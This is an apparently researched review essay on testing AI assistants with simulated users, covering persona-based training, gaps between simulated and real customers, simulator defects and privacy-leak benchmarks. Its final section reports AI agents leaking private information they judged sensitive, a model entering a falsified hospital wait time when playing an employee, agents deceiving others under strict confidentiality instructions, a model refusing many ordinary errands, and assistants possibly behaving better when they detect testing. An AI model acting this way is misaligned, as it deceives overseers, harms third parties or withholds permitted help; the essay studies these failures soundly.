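*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users both to train and to test a proactive assistant, which offers help without being asked and so has to decide when to speak and what to say. The simulated users' personas came from a public dataset based on US census statistics. They include age, job, family and lifestyle, but no preferences about assistants.

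GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each persona. At moments when an assistant might speak up, the simulated user judged a proposed message, explained its judgement and wrote the message it would have preferred. This produced about 100,000 training examples. In one, a 52-year-old human resources worker is showering and grooming at 6:30 in the morning. He wants no notifications until he has nearly finished, and then only something calm and concise. These preferences are plausible, but the model added them to a profile that mentions only that he values organisation, efficiency and predictable routines. The message he supposedly preferred opens with "moving smoothly through your routine", which seems to conflict with his request for concise messages.

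Five people reviewed a sample of the examples and rated 67.4 per cent usable, 24.9 per cent borderline and 7.7 per cent unusable. They gave the lowest marks for diversity. They judged whether a plausible person could hold each preference, which is a weaker test than asking whether people like the persona do hold it. Work made up 24.0 per cent of the activities in the schedules, compared with 6.5 per cent in a US time-use survey weighted to match the personas.

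The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, to recognise which kinds of preference matter at a given moment and to write a suitable message. The five kinds are timing, priorities, control over the assistant's actions, style and context. The assistant then adapts to each user through *activation steering*, which changes the model's internal activations while it writes and leaves its weights alone:

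h′ = h + the sum over the five kinds k of α(k) × v(k)

Here h is the original activation. The direction v(k) is the average activation for texts describing what the user wanted, minus the average for messages the user rejected or ignored. The strength α(k) grows with repeated complaints and decreases without them.

The study's two main scores measure timing and quality. The timing score is the share of moments when the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matches what the simulated user finds acceptable. A user who is cooking, for example, might accept an interruption while washing their hands but not while cutting ingredients. The quality score covers only the messages the assistant sends. The simulated user rates each message from 1 to 5 for timing, intrusiveness (reversed, so that higher is better), usefulness, relevance and respect for the user's control. The quality score is the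 average of these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

In the paper's worked example, the assistant offers to review slide timings while a man prepares for a client presentation. He rejects the interruption, so the timing score for that moment is 0. His ratings of 5, 2, 3, 2 and 4 average 3.2, which gives a quality score of (3.2 − 1) / 4 = 0.55. If the ratings follow the order of the questionnaire, he gave the timing a 5, the highest rating, even though he rejected the interruption.

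Before adaptation to individual users, training raised the average timing score from 0.140 to 0.817 and the quality score from 0.797 to 0.915. The timing gain is large partly because the starting score was so low; a coin flip would match the simulated user about half the time. If the untrained model made a definite choice at every moment, an assistant that always did the opposite would have scored 0.860, better than the trained one. The untrained model may have spoken almost constantly while most users wanted quiet, or stayed silent while most wanted it to speak, or it may often have given no usable answer. Learning a better default could then explain much of the rise. The study did not include an assistant that always speaks or one that always stays silent, so it is unclear how much the trained assistant learned about particular moments.

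### Changing only the simulated user

Xuan and colleagues also kept the trained assistant fixed and changed only the model playing the users.

| Model playing the users | Timing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.875 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.404 | 0.946 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.546 | 0.619 |

The timing score with GPT-4.1 as the user is higher here than 0.817, probably because this test used the assistant after it had adapted to each user. With Llama-3.1-70B as the user, the same assistant does worse than a coin flip. The researchers expected the assistant to do best on timing with GPT-4.1 because that model had also generated the training data. The assistant had learned GPT-4.1's judgments about when people want to be disturbed, which often differ from those of the other two models.

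The quality scores followed a different pattern: the users simulated by Llama disagreed most with the assistant about when to speak, yet rated its messages highest. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 lowered the quality score by 0.304, more than twice the gain of 0.118 from training. Claude may grade more harshly, in which case the untrained assistant might have scored even lower with it. The paper gives no scores for the untrained assistant with the other two simulators, so we can't tell whether the improvement would hold with them. Xuan and colleagues treat simulator scores as controlled comparisons rather than estimates of quality for real users. That seems right, but a comparison made with only one simulator may still reflect how that simulator scores messages.

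Adding personas does not solve this problem. Timing and quality improved when the researchers trained on 100 personas instead of 10, but got slightly worse with 1,000. They suggest that the extra personas mostly repeated similar preferences. Unlike *Elessar*'s agents, these 1,000 personas contain no real person's answers about assistants.

### What 34 people chose

The researchers also showed 34 people storyboards of everyday situations, each with two possible messages, one from the personalised assistant and one from a baseline without personalisation. Each participant saw 10 of the 40 pairs, in random order, and picked the message that felt more appropriate. They chose the personalised one 62 per cent of the time.

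The uncertainty depends on what counts as an independent observation. The standard error of a proportion p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of independent observations, and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

| Independent observations | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 340 choices | 2.6 points | about 57% to 67% |
| 34 people | 8.3 points | about 46% to 78% |

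The narrow interval is correct if one person's ten choices are no more alike than choices by ten different people, and the wide one if those ten choices carry no more information than a single choice. The truth is probably in between. If two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 340 choices are worth about 340 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 179 independent ones, and the interval runs from about 55 to 69 per cent. It would include 50 per cent only if the correlation were about 0.5 or more. So these participants probably preferred the personalised messages, at least on these 40 storyboards. But 29 of the 34 were under 35, and the researchers recruited them through university mailing lists and online boards. Xuan and colleagues treat each participant as one observation in their power analysis, and they call the 62 per cent descriptive evidence rather than a definitive estimate.

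A bigger problem is that the messages were personalised to synthetic personas, not to the participants. There is no particular reason why a reply that suits a simulated scientist in Hawaii should suit a student in Pennsylvania. The participants may have preferred these messages because they were better timed or more polite in general. That would be a useful result, but it would not show that the assistant can learn what a particular person wants.

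A follow-up with the same people came closer to testing this. Each participant rated ten messages from one of three assistants: one that adapted to their feedback, one that stayed the same, and one that alternated between the two. The adaptive assistant got higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction. But each group had only 11 or 12 people, and the researchers say they would need many more to test the differences reliably.

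### Re-running ten user studies

The 1,000-persona study builds on GIDEA, a simulation platform whose results have been compared more broadly with those from human studies. In *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GIDEA to re-run ten published user studies, with GPT-4o playing both the assistant and the participants. The simulated participants had backgrounds and personalities modelled on the original samples. They went through daily routines in a simulated home, responded to the assistant and filled in the original questionnaires. GPT-4o was given the study plan when playing the assistant, but only what a participant would be told when playing a participant.

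To compare the results, GPT-4o summarised the original findings and the simulated data for each of 25 research questions. A second model converted the summaries into vectors, and their average cosine similarity was 0.88, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. It is hard to know how good this score is. Two summaries about interruptions share many words, so they may score highly even if people welcome interruptions in one and resent them in the other. Some of the published studies may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

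In one study, participants ranked nine situations in which an assistant speaks up unprompted. The table gives the median ranks for three of them, where 1 means most useful, most appropriate or most invasive.

| Situation | Useful: simulated / real | Appropriate: simulated / real | Invasive: simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 9 / 9 |
| Health risk | 4 / 2 | 5 / 4 | 3 / 5 |
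| Clarifying a disagreement | 5 / 8 | 4 / 8 | 6 / 1 |

The simulated participants' responses matched those of real participants on emergencies, but were far off for an assistant that interrupts people to clarify a disagreement. Real participants ranked this as the most invasive of the nine, and one pointed out that it could hurt people's feelings. This is the most worrying mismatch in the table for a socially aware assistant, because a developer who trusted the simulation might ship the feature.

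The simulated participants were also too willing to engage. They accepted more of the assistant's invitations to talk than real people did, and when they set up a smart home, 70 per cent of their interactions were direct commands, compared with 44 per cent for real people. Xuan and colleagues attribute the extra engagement to things the simulation leaves out, such as emotion, mental workload, social hesitation and background noise. This bias makes interruptions look more welcome than they are. Agreement on broad outcomes can also hide differences between individuals. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired 40 shoppers with simulated twins. The twins mostly matched the shoppers' decisions about whether to buy, but only about 2 per cent of pairs chose the same product.

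### Testing designs on invented customers

Personas also let a developer change one thing about a user and keep everything else the same, which is nearly impossible with real people. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in some of the twelve studies they ran for companies, described in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*. For a home assistant, they made four versions of each of 50 personas, varying whether the user put comfort first or wanted the air conditioning to run for less time, and whether the user volunteered preferences or waited to be asked. A program checked whether the assistant had satisfied the persona's priority. The assistant did so 37 to 81 percentage points more often for users who put comfort first, whichever of three models played the users.

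Comparing two kinds of user under several simulators is more convincing than a single score, because a simulator that lowers scores may lower them for both, but the result isn't always clear. With a car assistant, the researchers compared users who volunteered their preferences with users who waited to be asked. When the task was to cancel a stop, users who volunteered their preferences got what they wanted 18 to 44 points more often with all three simulators. When the task was to add a breakfast stop for users who avoid tolls, they succeeded 14 points more often with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the simulator but 36 points less often with Claude Opus 5, although the assistant was the same. Developers using only one of these two simulators could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

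The persona can affect results as much as the model does. In another study, simulated clients of an accounting firm judged revised versions of a contract. With personas, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted a version with new payment and liability terms 17.25 points more often than one with new liability terms alone. Without personas, it accepted the combined version 15.5 points less often than the liability-only version. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the personas may not fully explain the change. Zhu and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test with people, and they note that their confidence intervals don't measure the gap between simulated and real behaviour.

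Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar gap in *PersonaEval* and plan to compare their simulated users with real ones. Their system selects 50 relevant personas for each application and stops chatbot conversations after at most eight turns. The simulated user then fills in a form rating the chatbot, so a model that tends to give high ratings will make customers appear satisfied. Human judges found that the conversations generally fitted the personas, but this doesn't show that real people would give the same ratings.

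## How closely do simulated users match real ones?

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to repeat its test with people. Two research teams did this with τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer. They kept the tasks, the assistant and the automatic check of the final database, but recruited people to play the customers. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used some of the shop tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also used the airline tasks, in which customers book, change or cancel flights.

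Yao and colleagues noticed that their simulated customer could be careless. In one conversation, it accepted a lamp the assistant recommended without checking the lamp's features. They argued that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, so assistants have to cope with such behaviour. This argument holds only if simulated customers make roughly the same mistakes as people, about as often.

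### Calibration error

Both teams measured calibration error, the average gap between an assistant's success rate with simulated users and with real ones, over groups of tasks:

calibration error = the sum over groups i of w(i) × |h(i) − s(i)|

Here h(i) is the success rate with people on the tasks in group i, s(i) is the rate with simulated users, and w(i) is the group's share of the total. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones with simulated users, but on 70 and 50 per cent with people. If the two groups have equal weight, overall success is 60 per cent with both simulated users and people. The calibration error is still 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 percentage points, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

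### Shoppers in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the model playing the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 shop tasks. The assistant succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. The researchers could not tell whether this was because Sonnet 4.5 is more capable or because its training data included τ-bench. A gap that large could change which of two assistants looks better if their developers tested them with different simulated customers. Xuan and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on the choice of model by cross-checking their personas with two other models.

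They then recruited nine groups of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group had about 40 people, except for speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over, of whom they found only 22. Each person completed four of 18 shop tasks. In one, the customer wants to swap a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one and a garden hose for the type they have just ordered. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions, so people and simulated customers started from the same neutral description. With simulated customers, the assistant succeeded in 50.0 per cent of runs on these tasks.

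| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Every row uses the same simulated runs, and the prompt did not ask for a particular dialect. The high error for speakers of African American Vernacular English is therefore largely because the assistant failed them more often, which the simulation did not show. The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 or over, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, though the second figure comes from the group of 22. Dialect also coincided with race in this sample, so the study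 can't establish that wording alone caused the failures.

Average success for speakers of Standard American English was almost the same as in the simulation. The calibration error for this group comes entirely from gaps at particular levels of difficulty, and the way the researchers set those levels inflates the gaps.

### Regression to the mean

Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer. They grouped the tasks by success rate into six difficulty levels, from 0 to 100 per cent, and picked three tasks from each. They also used the success rates from these five runs as the simulated results in the comparison with people.

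An extreme result is usually part luck, so a second measurement tends to be less extreme, an effect called regression to the mean. If the true success rate on a task is 20 per cent, the assistant will fail all of five simulated runs 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The task's measured success rate is then 0 per cent, and when people succeed at it 20 per cent of the time, the simulation seems to have underestimated the assistant.

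As a rough calculation, suppose simulated customers match people perfectly and the true success rates of tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Tasks with k successes in five runs then have an average true success rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Successes in five simulated runs | Simulated rate | Average true rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14.3% | 14.3 |
| 1 | 20% | 28.6% | 8.6 |
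| 2 | 40% | 42.9% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 60% | 57.1% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 80% | 71.4% | 8.6 |
| 5 | 100% | 85.7% | 14.3 |

The average gap in this example is 8.6 points, even though the simulation is perfect. The gap for speakers of Standard American English, 11.7 points, is not much larger. The built-in error would be smaller if more of the real tasks were nearly certain to succeed or fail, but having only three tasks at each level adds random error.

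Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the assistant look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. On the tasks where the assistant never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of American participants. Regression to the mean would account for nearly half of that gap in the example. It would not explain the drop on moderately difficult tasks, from 60 per cent with simulated users to 39.0 per cent with people. But the 60 per cent comes from 9 successes in 15 runs, with a standard error of up to about 13 points, so chance could explain much of the drop.

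The researchers also re-ran the 18 tasks after asking the simulated customers to be less polite. Eleven tasks moved to a different level, which the researchers take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But under the assumptions above, about 11 of the 18 would change level on a re-run even with the same prompt. Using a fresh set of simulated runs for the comparison would have avoided the problem. The evidence for the dialect gap is stronger, because both groups faced the same tasks and were compared with the same simulated benchmark.

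### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by grouping tasks according to the assistant's average success across all 31 of their simulators. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the assistant. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customers, with a success rate of up to 77.8 per cent.

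To see why, the researchers compared how people and simulators behaved. For each habit, such as sending very short messages, they took the human rate H and the simulator's rate M and computed a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0 per cent of people's messages but 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity score of 100 × 2/30, or about 7. The researchers averaged such scores within four areas (style, disclosure, clarification and reactions to errors), then combined them with calibration error and agreement in ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

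Simulators were more polite than real users, with GPT-4o using a polite phrase in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent of theirs. Simulators also gave more information at the start. One person returning an air purifier typed a name and postcode, answered questions as they came, and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences, explained that it had no order number, and finished in three. When the assistant made a mistake, people were more likely to repeat themselves bluntly or call the situation ridiculous, while simulators tended to apologise and propose something else. This last difference is the least certain, because the researchers counted words associated with complaint and changes of plan across whole conversations without checking that an error had come first.

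The human participants may be better behaved than real customers. A language model screened the conversations and removed those in which the participant had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. This is reasonable quality control for a study, but real customers are often careless, so simulated users could differ more from them than from the study's participants.

A simulator can match people's success rates without behaving like them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people as closely as one group of people matched another, with a calibration error of 8.1 points, but its overall index was only 60.3, one of the lowest. Such a simulator might be good enough for estimating how many refunds an assistant will process correctly, but it would be a poor guide to whether a user will take offence at a curt reply.

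### Attempts to make simulators more human

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator behave more like a person by telling it how real users differ from simulated ones. They tested this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The new prompt told the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
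|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Overall index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness improved, but the simulator became too hesitant and its success rates moved further from those of real users. The researchers call this a small first experiment, and a better prompt may exist. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. A persona can make a simulator behave more like a person but also change how difficult the task is or how much the simulated user cooperates, so outcomes match those of real users less closely.

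Training on human conversations has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues tested four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour, and all four scored well below the best general-purpose models. The fine-tuned models struggled to follow the detailed instructions of a customer-service task, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, got a better result in open-ended conversation. They trained copies of one assistant against different simulators and asked 283 people to compare them. The copy trained with a role-playing model beat the original 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58 per cent of the time. On an automated test, using a larger simulator helped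 only when it was fine-tuned. So human data can improve a simulator, but the benefit may depend on whether the simulated user is chatting freely or working through a list of instructions.

### Who decides whether a conversation succeeded?

The success rates above all come from τ-bench's automatic check. Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the assistant had completed their task. Participants reported success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the check scored as failures, and failure or only partial success in 33 per cent of those that passed. The check is therefore a poor guide to whether participants thought the assistant had succeeded.

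The participants' judgments aren't always right either. Someone may leave satisfied without knowing that the refund went to the wrong card, which a check of the database would show. But that check can also reject an acceptable solution that its designers didn't foresee. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the original still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one right answer, even after revisions. These faults affect both real and simulated users, so they matter more for the absolute success rates than for the comparison between the two groups.

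Replacing the database check with a language model's ratings creates a different error. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations slightly lower than people did on whether the task was complete, but much higher on the experience. It overrated how human the assistant seemed by more than half the scale. This is a serious flaw when testing socially aware assistants, because there is often no database to check and testers have only ratings of the experience.

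Simulated users can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, matched for difficulty. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures but only 24.5 per cent of the real ones. In the real conversations, the most common source of failure was the customer, who misunderstood something, was ambiguous or left out part of the request. A developer who sees only simulated failures would probably work on how the assistant carries out requests and spend too little time on helping people who are unclear.

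### Where simulators do better

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of simulated users. The researchers collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, on mathematics tutoring and document writing. People rated the assistants, and GPT-4o rated the same assistants in conversations with simulated users. The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, and compared the two rankings.

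With a basic prompt, the rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a detailed profile of each user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles covered things like message length, what the person already understood and how they gave feedback. A simulated tutoring conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

These correlations are useful for ranking assistants, but GPT-4o wrote each profile from the person's actual conversation, so the profile may hint at how well the assistant did. A tester with new users would have no such conversation. In the writing task, people also gave similar ratings to every assistant except two small, weak ones from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. A simulator that put those two assistants' six groups at the bottom and ordered the other 21 groups at random would get an average correlation of about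 0.52, close to the basic simulator's 0.55. The profile-based simulator's 0.70 probably reflects some ability to tell the other assistants apart.

Broad conclusions can also hold even when individual scores depend on which model simulates the user. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant does better when it can consult a user than when it works alone. With four different models as the user, GPT-4.1's success rate ranged from 26.7 to 40.0 per cent, but consulting the user helped overall with all four. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for quick comparisons of many assistants, followed by a smaller set of conversations with people. Those conversations would show whether the ranking holds, and could also be used to correct the simulated results statistically.

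### Ten deliberate defects

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested ways to tell when a user simulator is bad. They work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Arena, a company known for ranking AI models by users' votes. They started with real sessions in which people and assistants built things such as web apps and games, and re-ran them with simulated users.

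Then they introduced ten defects, one at a time. Four changed who the simulated user was or what it wanted: a different goal, missing requirements, a different writing style or another language. The other six made the user approve broken work, stop early, give all its requirements at the start, suggest fixes to the code, favour one particular assistant, or stay dissatisfied whatever the assistant did. A set of measures passed if at least one of them gave the defective version a reliably lower score.

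The measures from *SimulatorArena* and from SWE-Together, a test of coding assistants, each detected six of the ten defects. Those from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five. The behavioural index of Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none, though they had developed it for customer service. None of the four detected a simulated user who favoured one assistant, the defect most likely to distort a leaderboard. Some defects even improved the scores. When every simulated user in a group approved broken work, VISTA's best measure ranked the sound group above that group only about 1 per cent of the time.

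This defect also occurs in unaltered sessions. In one, the simulated user asked two assistants for a logo and banner for a video channel. One assistant delivered image files and the other only wrote prompts for making the images elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

The researchers' own measures caught all ten defects, but this is less impressive because they designed the measures in response to gaps the same defects had exposed. Detecting a fall in an average score is also easier than identifying the bad conversations. For the five defects that concern an individual user, a threshold that let through 5 per cent of defective conversations would have kept only 10 per cent of the sound simulated ones. The researchers' comparison of overall behaviour also missed simulated users who stopped early, because the sound simulator talked for longer than real people do and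 stopping early made its behaviour more like theirs.

Finally, they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. *Ranking* measures how closely the order of nine assistants based on simulated reactions matches the order based on real users' reactions. *Group behaviour* compares how simulated and real users behave overall, and *individual fidelity* measures whether each simulated user kept the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represented. The three profile-based simulators are the researchers' own.

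| Simulator | Ranking | Group behaviour | Individual fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| *SimulatorArena* method | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6-Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench method | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator came first in all three columns. The *SimulatorArena* method ranked the assistants best, with a correlation equivalent to putting 30 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the right order. Sonnet 5 resembled people more closely, but its correlation was equivalent to only 26 correct pairs. Developers therefore have to choose a simulator to suit their purpose, because one that scores high for realism may not rank assistants well. The reference ranking is itself indirect, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred users' satisfaction from what they wrote.

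### People playing a part

The people in both τ-bench studies were also acting. They were paid to pursue an assigned goal, such as returning an air purifier they had never owned. The studies can therefore compare how real and simulated users phrase a request, when they disclose something and how they react to mistakes. They give no evidence about what the participants themselves would have wanted, or whether they would have contacted the shop at all. In *SimulatorArena*, participants could at least choose a problem or topic that interested them.

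Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied people with something at stake, using 2,790 conversations between a sales program and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the start of a real conversation and the customer's profile, and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

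Simulated messages were keener than real ones by only 0.09 points for customers who eventually bought, but by 0.40 points for those who did not. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5 per cent of their messages, compared with 25.1 per cent for real non-buyers. Where a real person wrote that they were busy and then went silent, the simulated one tended to ask about the price.

With the ordinary prompt, Chen's simulated customers were too interested on average, both for buyers and for non-buyers. This is stronger evidence of a flaw in the simulator than the difference between the two groups, which Chen treats as the main failure. Even a perfect simulator would show some difference, because it is given only the start of the conversation, which doesn't show who will pay in the end. Its messages would be a little too keen for the people who later walk away and not keen enough for those who buy.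 When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, its average bias fell to about a fifth, and the remaining error shifted partly to the buyers. Chen counts this as a failed fix, but it is roughly what one would expect from an improved simulator.

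## Does good behaviour in a test carry over to use?

An assistant that did well with simulated users could do badly in use, even if those users behaved exactly like real ones. The test may include too few of the situations that cause problems. The assistant may also identify the right action but not take it, or behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

### The mix of contexts

An assistant's overall failure rate depends on how often each context comes up:

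overall failure rate = the sum over contexts c of f(c) × r(c)

Here f(c) is the share of interactions that happen in context c, and r(c) is the failure rate there. Suppose an assistant answers messages and discloses something it shouldn't in 1 per cent of one-to-one chats and 30 per cent of group chats. If group chats are rarer in the test than in real use, the test will underestimate the overall failure rate.

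| | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one chats | 1% | 99% | 90% |
| Group chats | 30% | 1% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1.3% | 3.9% |

These numbers are invented, but group chats do seem to be harder for language models. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that models leak substantially more private information in group conversations than one-to-one tests suggest. A message to a group has to be appropriate for every member, and earlier tests of contextual privacy had covered only conversations with one person.

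A developer who sees no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

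O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a business statistics textbook, points out that the rule needs independent trials with a constant probability of failure. The limit applies to real use only if the developer also draws the trials at random from real use. Suppose a new version of the assistant never fails in one-to-one chats but still fails in 30 per cent of group chats. A test of 300 chats with the mix above includes three group chats, and all three go well 34 per cent of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). In that case, the developer would put the failure rate below 1 per cent, although it is 3 per cent in real use.

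Repeating the same scenarios doesn't help much either. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested whether agents leak protected information during 936 harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, leaked in 32.5 per cent of tasks on the first run. Over repeated runs, it leaked at least once in 46.0 per cent. If every task had the same independent chance of a leak on each run, it would have leaked in 54 per cent of tasks after only two runs. The leaks must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, and a developer learns more from a new task than from another run of an old one. Leak rates also varied with the software around the model, so a result from one agent framework may not hold in another.

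### Knowing the norm and breaking it

An assistant can also fail in a context that the test covers, if the test only requires it to identify the right action and not to take it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, measured both what models judge to be right and what they do. They collected 493 improper flows of information, such as telling a manager that an employee is talking to other companies about a new job. They expanded each into a story, then into a record of an agent that has read the relevant emails and calendar entries but not yet sent anything. Each model answered whether the flow would be acceptable and, separately, wrote the final message.

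GPT-4 gave the right answer in 97.6 per cent of cases but leaked the information in 26.4 per cent. Claude 3 Sonnet was right in 99.8 per cent and leaked in 38.3 per cent. Adding an instruction to protect privacy lowered GPT-4's leak rate only to 24.5 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the models' judgment. The right answer was "no" every time, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100 per cent. The question also named the exact flow, whereas an agent writing an email has to notice the problem by itself.

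Later work supports both doubts. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test and found that GPT-4o recognised sensitive information 98.0 per cent of the time but leaked it in 33.1 per cent of cases. Its written reasoning before a leak rarely mentioned privacy. The researchers then told models to list every flow of information in the task and judge each one before writing. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33.1 to 8.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1 to 7.3 per cent. Of DeepSeek-R1's 36 remaining leaks, 18 involved flows it had wrongly judged acceptable, and only 11 involved flows it had judged improper but disclosed anyway. Much of the original gap between recognising sensitive information and protecting it therefore seems to come from models not considering privacy while they worked.

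A fairer comparison would give the model the same options when it judges and when it acts. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with 248 scenarios. In one, a hospital will receive a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes, and the true figure is 38. When the small open model OLMo-3-7B was asked what an employee called Dana should do, it chose to report 38. When it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. The model acted against its own judgment in about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, more often than in matched versions without the pressure.

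Three of the five models in the study showed no detectable gap, so it is not inevitable. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 started from the same base model, but only Meta's model had the gap, so the later training must have made the difference. The models could reason before they judged but had to give their choice of action as a single letter, which may explain part of the gap. When the two models with a gap reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions moved back towards their own judgment. A non-moral exercise of the same length had less effect, so the content of the reasoning matters.

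However, reasoning doesn't always help the people affected. In scenarios where following a written approval rule would harm an absent third party, reasoning still pushed OLMo-3 towards following it. A phone assistant with a rule to stay silent in meetings might likewise become more likely to ignore Bob's emergency the longer it thinks.

Newer and larger models still leak, some far more often than others. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday errands in a set of simulated personal apps. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 per cent of 117 scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 per cent, though Gemini completed more of the errands. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8 per cent but refused 41.9 per cent of the errands.

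In these tests, the agents read the state of the apps as text. When Opus had to operate the apps itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs where it produced a message or other output. In one run, a user asked it to tell Nora what remained on a to-do list, and it sent her all twelve items, including ones about a vet and a plumber. Fourteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but Wang and colleagues also found more leaking with working tools. OpenAI's o3 leaked in 17.4 per cent of cases when it was given a prepared record, and in 26.3 per cent when it used working email and note-taking tools, where failed and redundant searches cluttered the task.

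Instructions can change the results as much as the choice of model. In *Trilemma* (2026), workplace agents had access to private messages in which someone said they preferred not to work with a particular colleague. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71 per cent of the agents disclosed this preference. A moderate instruction reduced the share to 29 per cent, and a strong one reduced it to 1 per cent. But the strong instruction also led agents to deceive others more often, and they still disclosed details of work experience from the same messages. A tester who checked only whether agents disclosed the preference would have missed both problems.

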